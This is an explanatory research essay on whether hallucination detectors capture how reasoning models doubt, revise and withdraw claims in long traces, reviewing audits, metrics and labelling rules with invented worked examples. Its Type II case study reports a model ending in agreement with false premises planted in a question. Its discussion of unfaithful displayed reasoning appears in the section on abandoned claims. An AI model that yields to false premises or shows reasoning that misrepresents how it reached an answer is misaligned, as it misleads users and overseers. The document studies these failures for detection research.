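# Do hallucination detectors capture how long reasoning traces doubt, revise and reject claims?

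## Reasoning traces, hallucination detectors, and what "capturing" revision means

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or long chain of thought, before it answers. A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim presented as fact. A hallucination detector is any procedure that scores how likely a model's output is to contain a hallucination, based on the output and sometimes on numbers from inside the model. Researchers designed most detectors for a single finished response, but in a trace the model may state something, go back over it and take it back before it answers.

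Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked whether existing detectors "effectively capture the reflective and metacognitive dynamics" of long chains of thought. Reflection here means a passage in which the model evaluates its earlier reasoning, whether or not it then changes anything. Metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge and reasoning, and using what one notices to decide what to do next. They tested this by running seven detectors and measuring how well each distinguished hallucinated outputs from sound ones. That is a reasonable interpretation of "capture", but there are at least two others, and a detector can do well on one while failing another.

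### From a response to a trace

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) writes the process as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces intermediate reasoning T and an answer A. Users could already get a T from ordinary chat models by showing them worked examples or adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 produce one without being asked. They have much the same architecture as the chat models they were built from, but they are trained differently. DeepSeek-R1 popularized a recipe in which a simple function checks the outcome and assigns a reward, usually all or nothing. A false sentence halfway through the trace doesn't lower that reward as long as the answer is correct.

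Traces are also long. Lu and colleagues built their test questions from Requests for Comments, the documents that specify internet protocols. In one group of hallucinated cases, the average trace ran to 1,409 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the average answer to 211, so a detector that reads the trace instead of the answer has nearly seven times as much text to process. The traces in that group held about 53 claims each. Lu and colleagues represent a trace as a graph with claims as its nodes. Some edges run from a claim to whatever the model builds on it, others run back to an earlier claim that the model revisits, and "drop edges" mark where the model abandons a claim and builds nothing further on it.

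Those dropped claims complicate detection because a false one may do no harm. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that an error the model mentions and then discards does not spread into later steps, and that even a long failed branch can be harmless if the model discards it before answering. They also caution that the displayed reasoning is generated text and not necessarily a transcript of the computation that produced the answer.

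The example trace below and all its figures are invented. The question is what the capital of Australia is and when Parliament moved there.

1. The capital of Australia is Canberra.
2. Parliament moved there in 1927.
3. Before that, Parliament sat in Sydney.
4. Wait, was it Sydney? Maybe I'm only thinking of the biggest city.
5. No, that doesn't hold up, and the question doesn't ask for it. Drop it.
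6. So the answer is Canberra, 1927.

The final answer, "Canberra; Parliament moved there in 1927", is right. Step 3 is false, since Parliament sat in Melbourne. The model makes the claim in step 3, doubts it in step 4 and rejects it in step 5 without replacing it. If step 5 had been "No, it was Melbourne", the model would have corrected the claim instead of rejecting it. Rejected and corrected claims are both *withdrawn claims*. The claims in steps 1 and 2 are *adopted claims*, meaning the trace ends up supporting them.

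### How detectors turn text into a score

The detectors that need the least computation use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are at one position, H = −Σ p ln p, usually over the K most probable candidates. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model actually wrote, so it rises when the model writes tokens it had given low probability. Either way, the detector averages over the text, and the researcher picks a cut-off on a validation set. Suppose that in step 3, at the word "Sydney", the model gave 0.45 to "Sydney", 0.35 to "Melbourne" and 0.20 to "a" (as in "a temporary building"). The entropy there is about 1.05 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the other 59 tokens of the trace average 0.30, the mean for the whole trace is 0.31, so the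 one very uncertain word barely changes the average. Step 4 may add a little more entropy if the model could easily have continued with something other than "Wait", but the formula doesn't connect that doubt with step 3.

CCP (claim-conditioned perplexity, in Lu and colleagues' wording) tries to keep only the uncertainty that bears on facts. It splits the text into single factual claims. For each token in a claim it takes the most probable alternatives and passes them to a natural language inference model, which judges whether one piece of text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. CCP throws out the "neither" group and computes

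token confidence = (probability of the entailing candidates) ÷ (probability of the entailing and contradicting candidates together).

In the example, the method ignores "a" because it neither confirms nor contradicts "Sydney", so the confidence is 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.56. The method then combines the token confidences into a score for each claim and averages the claim scores. If the claims in steps 1 and 2 score 0.98 and 0.95, the trace averages 0.83, compared with 0.97 without step 3. The trace therefore scores lower because of an error that the model has already rejected.

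A second source of signals is the model's internal computation. Attention weights record how much each token draws on itself and other tokens, and one detector averages the logarithm of the weight that each token gives to itself, (1/T) Σ ln Aᵢᵢ for a text of T tokens. It treats low self-attention as a sign of hallucination. Another detector uses the hidden states, the lists of numbers by which a layer of the network represents each token. It computes the singular values of their covariance matrix (roughly, how far the representations spread in each independent direction) and averages the logarithms of those values. It treats a high average as a sign of rich, orderly representations and a low one as a warning. Both methods give one number per layer for the entire text, and the researcher keeps the layer that did best on the validation set. Steps 3 to 5 enter these averages as about forty more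 tokens. A retraction may affect the hidden states, since each one depends on everything before it, but neither formula was designed to isolate that effect.

SelfCheckGPT compares a model's responses to the same prompt, without access to the model's internals. The model first writes a main response at temperature 0 (always taking the most probable token), then N more at temperature 1, which adds randomness. The detector compares each sentence of the main response with every sample. In one version, a sentence's score is the average probability, according to an inference model, that a sample contradicts it. Suppose ten samples each mention where Parliament sat before 1927, and six give Melbourne, three give Sydney and one gives "not sure". The six Melbourne samples contradict step 3, so it gets a score of about 0.6, which raises the trace's score. If the detector checks only the final answer,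 all ten samples agree with it and the score is near zero.

Semantic entropy also works from samples, but it measures the spread of their meanings. The detector samples several answers to one question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so that "in Melbourne" and "Melbourne was the seat" count as one meaning. With p(c) as the share of the samples, or of their probability, that falls into cluster c,

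H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

For the ten samples above, which fall 6/3/1 into three meanings, this gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum semantic entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten samples had been "Sydney", they would form one cluster with p = 1, and the semantic entropy would be 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would get the same score. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across samples, so it can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

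For long texts, as Lu and colleagues describe the procedure, the detector splits the text into claims, writes several questions about each claim, samples answers to every question and averages the entropies. The result for the Canberra trace depends on where the detector is applied. The entropy is 0 for the final answer and 0.90 for the claim in step 3. Each score is correct for the text it covers, but the second is misleading if it counts against the answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that sampling methods usually compute their scores over complete responses or over the meaning of final answers. That makes it hard to tell whether they measure the quality of the reasoning or only agreement about its conclusion.

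A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. The simplest kind takes one hidden state h and returns 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), with w and b fitted to examples already labelled true or false. What a probe measures depends on its labels and on where one reads it. At the end of step 3, a probe fitted to the truth of individual sentences should give a high score, while one fitted to whether the final answer will be right should give a low score, and both scores would be correct. Yu and colleagues note that probes can give early warnings, but that their signals often depend on the checkpoint, the particular trained version of the model. HDM2, one of the detectors that Lu and colleagues ran, is a hybrid that sorts sentences into four classes, checks claims about the supplied context by retrieval, and checks common knowledge against the internal representations of a second, frozen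 language model.

The last method is to ask the model how sure it is and subtract the stated probability from 1. This requires only chat access. If the model states 95% confidence in "Canberra, 1927", the score is 0.05. The score applies to the answer and doesn't cover step 3 unless someone asks about that step.

### Who gets to see the trace

Outsiders can run only the detectors that work with what the model's developer releases. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page for Claude models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers using these models can get a summary written by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return this summary by default. Newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an empty field unless the developer turns the summary on.

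OpenAI has a similar policy for its hosted models. Its guide *Reasoning models*, written around GPT-5.5, says that the raw reasoning tokens are hidden but a summary is available on request. The exception is gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host those models how to pass the raw text on to users, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not do so for the time being. Google lets developers turn on "thought summaries", which its *Gemini thinking* describes as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. In an example in the Japanese documentation, *Gemini の思考*, Gemini 3.8 Flash streams such summaries along with an encrypted signature.

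Token probabilities can also be unavailable. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's older o-series models on its Azure cloud lists both log-probabilities and the temperature setting as unsupported. Without log-probabilities, users can't compute token entropy, perplexity or CCP. The lack of a temperature setting is less serious for SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, because users can still send the same question ten times. But they can't follow the published recipe of one response at temperature 0 and the others at 1.

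A summary is a poor substitute for the full trace when the subject is revision. A summary of the Canberra trace might well read "recalled the capital and the year of the move" and omit Sydney, leaving no withdrawn claim to detect. Yu and colleagues work through a real case of lost detail, in which a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33 and answered 27 instead of 3. With the full trace, an evaluator can find the error in step 3, where the model took 1024 to leave a remainder of 29 instead of 1, and follow it into the later products. With an illustrative summary that mentions only modular arithmetic and the result 27, an evaluator can still catch the wrong answer by recalculating from the question, but can't see how the model reached it.

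Outside researchers can use stated confidence and agreement among final answers with nearly any model. Detectors that score the trace's own sentences need the raw text, and those that use attention or hidden states also need the weights. Outside work on internal signals therefore has to use open-weight models. Lu and colleagues, for instance, ran their comparison on a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Only the developers of the largest hosted models can directly check how far such results apply to those models.

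### What AUROC measures

Most studies report a detector's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated case above a random sound one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three hallucinated cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure clearly below that means the detector tends to score sound cases higher than hallucinated ones.

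AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten would leave it at 89%, so, as Yu and colleagues stress, it does not show whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error. But AUROC is harder to inflate than recall, the share of hallucinated cases that a detector catches. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% and an AUROC of 50%.

The kind of case that goes into the pairs matters just as much. A case can be a final answer, a whole trace or a single step, and the same detector can have quite different figures for each. For example, the Canberra trace counts as sound when the case is the final answer, but as a hallucination when the case is step 3, at least under a rule that ignores step 5.

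### Three senses of "capture"

*Robustness to revision* is the weakest sense of "capture". A detector has it if it still separates true from false final answers when the trace contains withdrawn claims. Averaged CCP is at risk here, because it lowered the confidence of a correct output over the withdrawn claim about Sydney. Semantic entropy over final answers is safer because it doesn't use the trace. If the model's answers agree when it is right and vary when it is wrong, the detector works however much revision came before them.

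*Claim tracking* is a stricter test, which requires the detector to register which claims stand at each point of the trace. The claim about Sydney stands after step 3, is in doubt after step 4, and has been dropped after step 5. Semantic entropy over final answers fails this test. A second trace could be identical except that step 5 is "Yes, Sydney is right", and still end with the answer "Canberra, 1927". The detector would give both traces a 0, even though only the original drops the false claim.

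A detector can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose it tracks every claim perfectly, and the model writes that Parliament moved to Canberra in 1913, never questions it, and gives that year as its answer. The detector correctly records the claim as adopted, but tracking alone can't show that the year is wrong. Tracking claims and checking facts are separate abilities, so a detector could do the first perfectly and still have an AUROC of 50% on final answers.

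A detector captures revision in the third sense, *use of revision as evidence*, if the pattern of doubt and revision improves its prediction beyond what the answer and the trace's length already give. Length matters because longer traces have more room for words like "wait", so a detector that counts such words may in effect be counting tokens. The relationship between length and hallucination also varies. In Lu and colleagues' data, traces that hallucinated about facts presumably in the model's training data averaged 1,409 tokens, against 1,029 for correctly answered controls. On questions with planted errors, the traces that ended in hallucination were shorter, averaging 1,173 tokens against 1,254 for those that rejected the error.

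An example with invented numbers shows how a detector can capture revision in the first two senses but not the third. Take 100 traces of equal length, with answers whose wording gives no clue to whether they are correct. Forty of the traces contain a withdrawn claim, and 20 of those end in a wrong answer. Of the other 60, only six do. A crude detector gives a score of 1 to any trace with a withdrawal and 0 to the rest. Its AUROC over all 100 traces is about 75%, so revision does carry evidence here and the detector uses it. But the 40 traces with a withdrawn claim, where robustness to revision matters, all get the same score, so the detector's AUROC among them is 50%, no better than chance. The detector also doesn't track claims, because it records whether the model withdrew something but not what it withdrew.

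## Reflection: what models do when they go back over their reasoning

A detector has to find revisions before it can use them as evidence. The obvious method, searching the trace for words like "wait", misses some revisions and flags some text that isn't revision. In reflection, the model evaluates its own earlier reasoning, but several other things look similar. The table shows different ways the model might continue after the false sentence in the Canberra trace, "Before that, Parliament sat in Sydney".

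| Next sentence | What it is | Reflection? | Does the Sydney claim still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So until 1927 it was in Sydney." | Repetition | No | Yes |
| "Perhaps it had been there since 1901." | Hedging | No | Yes |
| "Alternatively, it may have moved between cities." | Exploring an alternative | No | Yes, for now |
| "Wait, was it Sydney? Yes, Sydney." | Reflection that confirms | Yes | Yes |
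| "Wait, that's wrong. It was Melbourne." | Reflection that corrects | Yes | No |
| "Until 1927, then, it sat in Melbourne." | Correction without a marker | No | No |

A hedge qualifies a claim as the model makes it, so it doesn't involve going back over earlier reasoning. An alternative starts a second line of thought without rejecting the first. Correction describes what happens to a claim, and it can happen with or without reflection.

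The confirming "wait" counts as reflection because the model checked whether its claim was true, although a careless check can read exactly like a careful one. If the model had written "Wait, Parliament sat in Sydney, so the move came in 1927", the sentence would contain a marker but only repeat the claim without evaluating it. The switch to Melbourne, by contrast, comes with no marker or other sign that the model detected a mistake, so a reader can find the correction only by comparing the two claims.

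Keyword counts get both of these cases wrong. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses two English markers, "Wait" and "But", although "But" often marks an ordinary contrast. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts a whole response as reflective if it contains a single expression such as "hold on", "let me check" or "verify". In one of its examples, a model makes a sign error in a problem about two buckets on a pulley, corrects it and reaches the right speed of 4.43 m/s. The response would still have counted as reflective if the model had written "let me check" and found nothing.

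Other researchers have a language model read the trace, but they define reflection differently. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) labels each chunk of a trace as "progress" or "review", and review includes restating earlier material. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) locates every point where the reasoning model reaches a candidate answer and counts everything between two successive candidates as a reflection, regardless of wording. This method catches changes of answer that the wording doesn't signal, but it misses any doubt before the first candidate. In the Canberra trace, the full answer first appears in step 6, so by this method the trace contains no reflection, even though the model doubts and drops a claim in steps 4 and 5.

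### The audit of RFC traces

Lu and colleagues use the definition closest to the one used here. They count the moments when a model "evaluates or critiques its own reasoning, either positively or negatively". Their audit covers 1,515 questions about Requests for Comments (RFCs), the internet standards documents. DeepSeek-R1 generated the questions and answered each one five times, and the researchers sorted the questions into four groups by how the answers turned out.

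- **Type I ("seen but unlearned")** has 439 questions about facts that the model presumably met in training. A question qualified if its five answers were consistent and at least four were wrong.
- **The Type I control** has 500 questions whose five answers were consistent and free of errors.
- **Type II ("unseen or incorrect")** has 484 questions with three false statements planted in each. A question qualified if at least four of the five answers failed to correct all three.
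- **The Type II control** has 92 questions from the same pool, for which all five answers corrected all three errors.

Lu and colleagues report "hallucination passage rates" of 62.54% and 56.08%. These are the shares of generated questions that passed the Type I and Type II filters (439 of 702 and 484 of 863), and they don't measure how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use. The 10.66% of cases in which the model resisted the planted errors also reflects a strict filter, since one missed error in one of five answers disqualified a question. Another 287 of the 863 questions fell into neither group.

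GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, annotated the traces under human supervision. It marked each claim as hallucinated or not, and judged whether the trace adopted, corrected or rejected each hallucinated claim. It also gave each trace a single number for reflections. Lu and colleagues report the resulting averages for three of the four groups, but not how often the human reviewers agreed with these judgments.

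| Average per trace | Correct-answer control | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.77 | 52.66 | 38.67 |
| Reflections | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
| Hedging words ("perhaps", "maybe") | 16.92 | 37.14 | 25.67 |
| Hesitation words ("but wait", "hold on") | 12.73 | 27.85 | 15.83 |
| Interrogative sentences | 2.63 | 2.49 | 3.27 |
| False internal claims | 0.73 | 6.73 | 5.25 |
| of which adopted | 0.53 | 3.06 | 2.94 |
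| of which corrected | 0.12 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| of which rejected | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

"Internal" claims are those the model produced itself. In Type II traces, the model also had to deal with the planted errors, about three per trace. On average, it adopted 0.76 errors per trace, corrected 0.85 and rejected 1.33.

Type I traces contain 2.12 times as many reflections as the control traces and about 2.2 times as many hesitation words. (The paper reports the latter as "220% more", but the counts give 120% more.) Hesitation words outnumber reflections by roughly three to one in both groups, so a keyword search would find far more "reflections" than GPT-4o-mini did. The difference between groups can also depend on the measure, since Type II traces have 62% more reflections than the control traces but only 24% more hesitation words.

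In the Type I traces, the model withdrew more than half of its false claims, 3.66 of 6.73 per trace. In the control it withdrew only about a quarter of 0.73 per trace, and that total is doubtful because another row of the paper's table gives it as 0.25. A typical Type I trace therefore contains plenty of successful revision, but about three false claims remain.

### Does reflection amplify hallucination?

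Lu and colleagues conclude that it does: when a model goes back to a false claim, it tends to come away more confident in it. (Their abstract is more careful and says that models "may iteratively reinforce biases and errors" this way.) They write the change in confidence between an earlier claim p and its revisited version q as

Δconf = α · f + (1 − α) · g,

where f is the feedback from a neighbouring reasoning step, g is the pull of the user's prompt, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5, the feedback counts against the claim (f = −0.2), and the claim fits the prompt well (g = 0.4). Confidence then rises by 0.1 even though the only evidence points the other way. The numbers here are invented, and they have to be, because the audit didn't measure f, g or confidence. Lu and colleagues say in their limitations section that their findings about confidence come from reading individual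 cases.

Type I traces contain 2.12 times as many reflections as control traces, partly because they are longer. They average 52.66 claims, against 36.77 for control traces. Per claim, Type I traces have 0.177 reflections and control traces have 0.120, a ratio of about 1.5. Adjusting for length also lowers the ratio for hedging words to about 1.5.

The rest of the gap could come from the questions. The appendices show that Type I questions come from eleven fixed templates, nearly all of which ask for bibliographic facts such as an RFC's author, its publication date or the document it replaced. Each control question asks why something was designed as it was and combines at least three facts from a document, so it gives the model true premises to reason from, unlike a question about the publication date of RFC 36. The documents also differ in age. RFC numbers run roughly in order of publication,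 and the control uses nothing older than RFC 8484, while Type I goes back to RFC 10.

The filtering results show that the recall questions were harder than the "why" questions. Of 540 "why" questions, 500 got five correct answers, even though the prompt used to generate them asked for questions that would lead a model to make up plausible answers. Of 702 recall questions, at least 439 got consistently wrong answers. A model that can't recall a date may well write "maybe" and "wait" more often and also get the date wrong, without those words causing the error.

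Comparing Type II with the same control avoids part of this problem, since both groups consist of "why" questions about largely the same documents. Type II still has about 1.5 times as many reflections per claim. But every Type II question also contains three false statements for the model to object to, and the model withdrew about three-quarters of them. Some of the extra reflections presumably helped it do so. A better comparison would be between Type II and its own control, where the questions are of the same kind and only the outcome differs. If reflection amplifies errors, the model should reflect less on the 92 questions whose errors it rejected. Lu and colleagues give no reflection counts for that group.

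The paper also measures "amplification" directly, as the number of times a key claim recurs in the trace. For Type I it is 1.42, barely above the control's 1.31. For Type II it is 2.06, but there the key claims include the three planted statements, which a model would normally repeat when answering a question about them.

The individual cases are more persuasive as evidence that reflection can fail. In one Type I trace, the question is which RFC was made obsolete by RFC 3866. The model gives RFC 3866 a false title about Message-ID fields in email, when the document is about language tags in a directory protocol. It then writes "Wait" repeatedly as it considers RFC 822, RFC 1036 and RFC 2822, but it directs all of this doubt at the candidates. When it returns to the title, it states it more confidently than before and even "recalls" a search result that confirms it. It finally denies that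 RFC 3866 made anything obsolete. This denial fits poorly with the idea of a pull towards the prompt, since the question's premise that such a document existed was correct.

The Type II case fits that idea better. The model was asked why certain network nodes must validate a UDP checksum to prevent forged HMACs. An HMAC is a code computed with a secret key, so a forger without the key can't produce a valid one. A checksum uses no key and only catches damaged data. The reasoning trace contains this objection and, later, a statement that the HMAC should have its own check. The trace then introduces a made-up arrangement in which one check depends on the other, and ends in agreement with the false premise.

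Reflection did not stop the error in either case. To tell whether it made the error more likely, we would need to know what the model would have answered without it. The counts can't show this because they are totals per trace. They don't link each reflection to the claim it concerned, so we can't tell whether false claims the model revisited survived more often than those it didn't revisit. Yu and colleagues cite the audit in support of the hypothesis that unchecked claims accumulate over a trace, and grade the evidence for it as limited or mixed. They propose a test that would start from one fixed trace and vary how much the model verifies and when it stops.

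### How often reflection changes an answer

Reflection is easier to study in mathematics, because a simple program can mark every answer that a model considers. Kang and colleagues ran eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and collected 3,427 traces from each model. A language model extracted the candidate answers, and human annotators checked 426 of the extractions and judged about 94% of them correct. They define a reflection as the text between two candidate answers, and classify it by whether the answers before and after it are right.

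Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that the model kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, since a model that is already right has nothing to correct. Averaged over the five sets, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 18.8% of the time and its final answer 15.3%, so reflection reduced the error rate by nearly a fifth. On MATH500, the easiest set, it reduced the rate by two-thirds (from 7.8% to 2.6%), although some of those first "errors" may be extraction mistakes. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, it barely reduced the rate.

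Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, which lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9% and shortened the traces by 29.9%. So for this model, on these problems, going back over an answer does slightly more good than harm. I'm wary of generalizing that to all reflection, because Qwen3-8B writes almost 8,000 tokens on average before its first candidate, and the experiment doesn't remove any doubting and revising it does there.

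 The result therefore covers only second thoughts about a complete answer.

Models sometimes produce fewer of these reflections on harder problems. Six of the eight models produced more candidate answers per trace on MATH500 than on the harder AIME 2024. Magistral Small, for example, averaged 9.32 on MATH500 and 3.85 on AIME 2024. The RFC traces seem to show the opposite pattern, though Lu and colleagues count reflections anywhere in the trace. A detector that learned to treat more reflection as more doubt on one kind of question could get the relationship backwards on another.

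Training may explain why so much reflection is routine. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers. The models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The models learned to recheck their answers, but adding more examples of successful correction to the training data did not change how often they corrected themselves.

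Work from 2026 suggests that how much reconsidering helps depends on the subject. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a model's first attempt with a second one that includes a cue to reconsider. On maths problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On crosswords, the changes nearly cancelled out, at 5,380 and 5,004. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), Qwen-3-4B-Instruct had to find the earliest wrong step in arithmetic and equation-solving traces with one planted error, and in a fair share of cases it picked exactly the right step. The RFC results look much worse than the maths results, and one guess is that a model can check a sum by redoing it, but if it misremembers the title of RFC 3866, rereading the trace gives it nothing to check against. The crossword figures fit this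 guess.

### Abandoned branches

Hard questions may cause both the revision and the error, which undermines the RFC comparison. To control for difficulty, Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition maths problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and compared each trace only with others for the same question. If the traces for one question have an average review share of 50%, a trace with 60% counts as +10. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

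Even among traces answering the same question, those with more review were less likely to be correct for most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on maths. The association doesn't establish that review causes errors, since a model may review its work more when it has already run into difficulty.

A different measure did better. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of reasoning steps and mark the ones that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is

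FSF = failed steps ÷ all steps.

A trace with 40 steps, 10 of them in branches that the model abandoned, has an FSF of 0.25. "Failed" means only that the model abandoned the step, so a trace with a wrong answer can have an FSF of zero if the model never turned back. A lower FSF went with higher accuracy for all ten models on both maths and science. Neither length nor review share was related to accuracy that consistently. When Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem and kept the answer from the trace with the lowest FSF, accuracy on AIME 2025 was roughly 5 to 13 points higher than with a random pick.

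This is the best evidence so far that revision can give a detector information about the answer. However, Feng and colleagues tested each measure separately, so they don't show how much FSF adds once length is in the same model, which the third sense of "capture" requires. The selection experiment also doesn't establish causation, although they describe it as causal evidence, because choosing traces by any feature that correlates with correctness would raise accuracy.

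Their other experiment is closer to a causal test. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, deleted a failed branch from each, and had the model continue from that point eight times. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch left in | Branch deleted | Replaced by a short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
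| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

All of these traces ended in a wrong answer, so they probably contained a larger share of misleading text than usual, and cutting any long passage might have helped. Deleting a successful stretch of the same length would have been a useful control, but Feng and colleagues don't report one. The third row does suggest that content matters, though. Summarizing gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch removed the same long passage as deleting it, but recovered hardly any of the accuracy that deletion did.

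Experiments with code gave similar results. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small models tend to produce nearly the same program again when they can see their own failed attempt. Asking them to reflect on the failure first cut these near-identical repeats by about a third. Even so, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did 6.1 points better when it started over without seeing the old program. A 7-billion-parameter model did equally well either way, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. These were separate attempts, not one continuous trace, but in both settings the failed work seems to keep influencing the model after it has recognised the failure. A detector that deletes withdrawn claims before scoring a trace could therefore lose information about whether the answer is right.

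## What counts as a hallucination when a claim is later withdrawn

Before researchers can train or test a detector, they have to decide which outputs to label as hallucinations, and for long traces that choice changes the result. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) labelled about 2,800 traces from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in three ways. (The lead author, Haolang Lu, also led the audit of RFC traces.) They found that 48% of the traces ended in a wrong answer, the reasoning so far was in a corrupted state at 28% of the sentences, and 14% of the individual sentences were wrong. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore be right about 52% of the answers, 72% of the partial traces and 86% of the sentences.

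AUROC removes this distortion, since the useless detector would score 50% each time. But it doesn't settle whether a detector should flag a false claim that the model later withdraws.

### Five ways to label a trace

The simplest rule is to label the whole trace by its final answer. This suits a test of robustness to revision, because withdrawn claims have no effect on the label. However, bad reasoning can still reach a right answer by coincidence, and *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) gives this as a reason to score each step.

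A second rule is to label every sentence as true or false, even if the model later withdraws it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, had GPT-4.1-mini extract factual claims from traces and check them against a source text or web pages. Across six open models and two sets of knowledge questions, between 27% and 55% of the sentences contained a false claim. These figures include claims the model later withdrew, even though Atmakuru and Goyal also call a trace in which the model withdraws its false claims "technically completely factual".

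Atmakuru and Goyal have a good reason to count withdrawn claims as hallucinations. They trained models with rewards that depended only on the final answer, then took false claims from rewarded traces and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After training, the models picked the false claim 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false claims from questions outside the training set. On trivia questions, the increase was almost the same for withdrawn claims as for the others, differing by at most 0.18 points for any model. They note that a model that picks a false option from a list wouldn't necessarily produce it unprompted. Still, withdrawn claims may do harm if the trace is used to train the next version of the model, even if they don't affect someone who reads only the answer.

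Under a first-error rule, the annotator looks for the earliest wrong step and stops there. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several benchmarks that use this rule, including MR-GSM8K, MR-MATH and ProcessBench for mathematics and BIG-Bench Mistake for logic. PRMBench, by contrast, has error labels for every step.

Lu, Pan and colleagues give each sentence two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces wrong or unsupported information. The prefix label records whether the reasoning up to that sentence "has entered a hallucinated state". The prefix label can change from clean to corrupted and back again as the trace continues.

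*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives each step one label, but the label depends on the earlier steps. Under its *error propagation* rule, a step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying something new. Under *error cessation*, a step counts as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

### The same traces under each rule

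The five traces below are invented. The question is how many years Australia's Parliament sat in Melbourne, and the right answer is 26, from 1901 to 1927.

- **Rejected at once:** (1) It first sat in Sydney. (2) No, drop that. (3) It opened in Melbourne in 1901 and left in 1927, so 26 years.
- **Corrected, but the consequence stays:** (1) It opened in 1903. (2) It left in 1927, so that's 24 years. (3) Wait, it opened in 1901. (4) So the answer is 24 years.
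- **Only supposed:** (1) Suppose it opened in 1903. (2) Then the answer would be 24 years. (3) But it opened in 1901, so it's 26 years.
- **True claim abandoned:** (1) It met in Victoria's Parliament House. (2) I can't confirm that, so leave it out. (3) From 1901 to 1927 is 26 years.
- **Errors that cancel:** (1) It opened in 1903. (2) It left in 1929. (3) So the answer is 26 years.

The numbers in the table are the sentences that an annotator would mark as wrong.

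| Case | Final answer | Every sentence | First error | Step and prefix | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected at once | Sound | 1 | 1 | Step 1; prefix corrupted at 1, clean from 2 | 1 |
| Corrected, but the consequence stays | Hallucinated | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | Steps 1, 2, 4; prefix corrupted at 1, 2 and 4, unclear at 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Only supposed | Sound | None, or 1 and 2 if read literally | None, or 1 if read literally | None, or 1 and 2 if read literally; prefix clean at the end | None, or 1 and 2 if read literally |
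| True claim abandoned | Sound | None | None | None | None |
| Errors that cancel | Sound | 1, 2 | 1 | Steps 1, 2; prefix corrupted at 1 and 2, clean at 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The first two cases get the same first-error label, although the first trace recovers and the second ends in a wrong answer. In the second, the model corrects the date but not the total it calculated from the wrong date, which makes the prefix hard to label at sentence 3. Yu and colleagues warn that accepting a local edit doesn't establish that the outcome has recovered.

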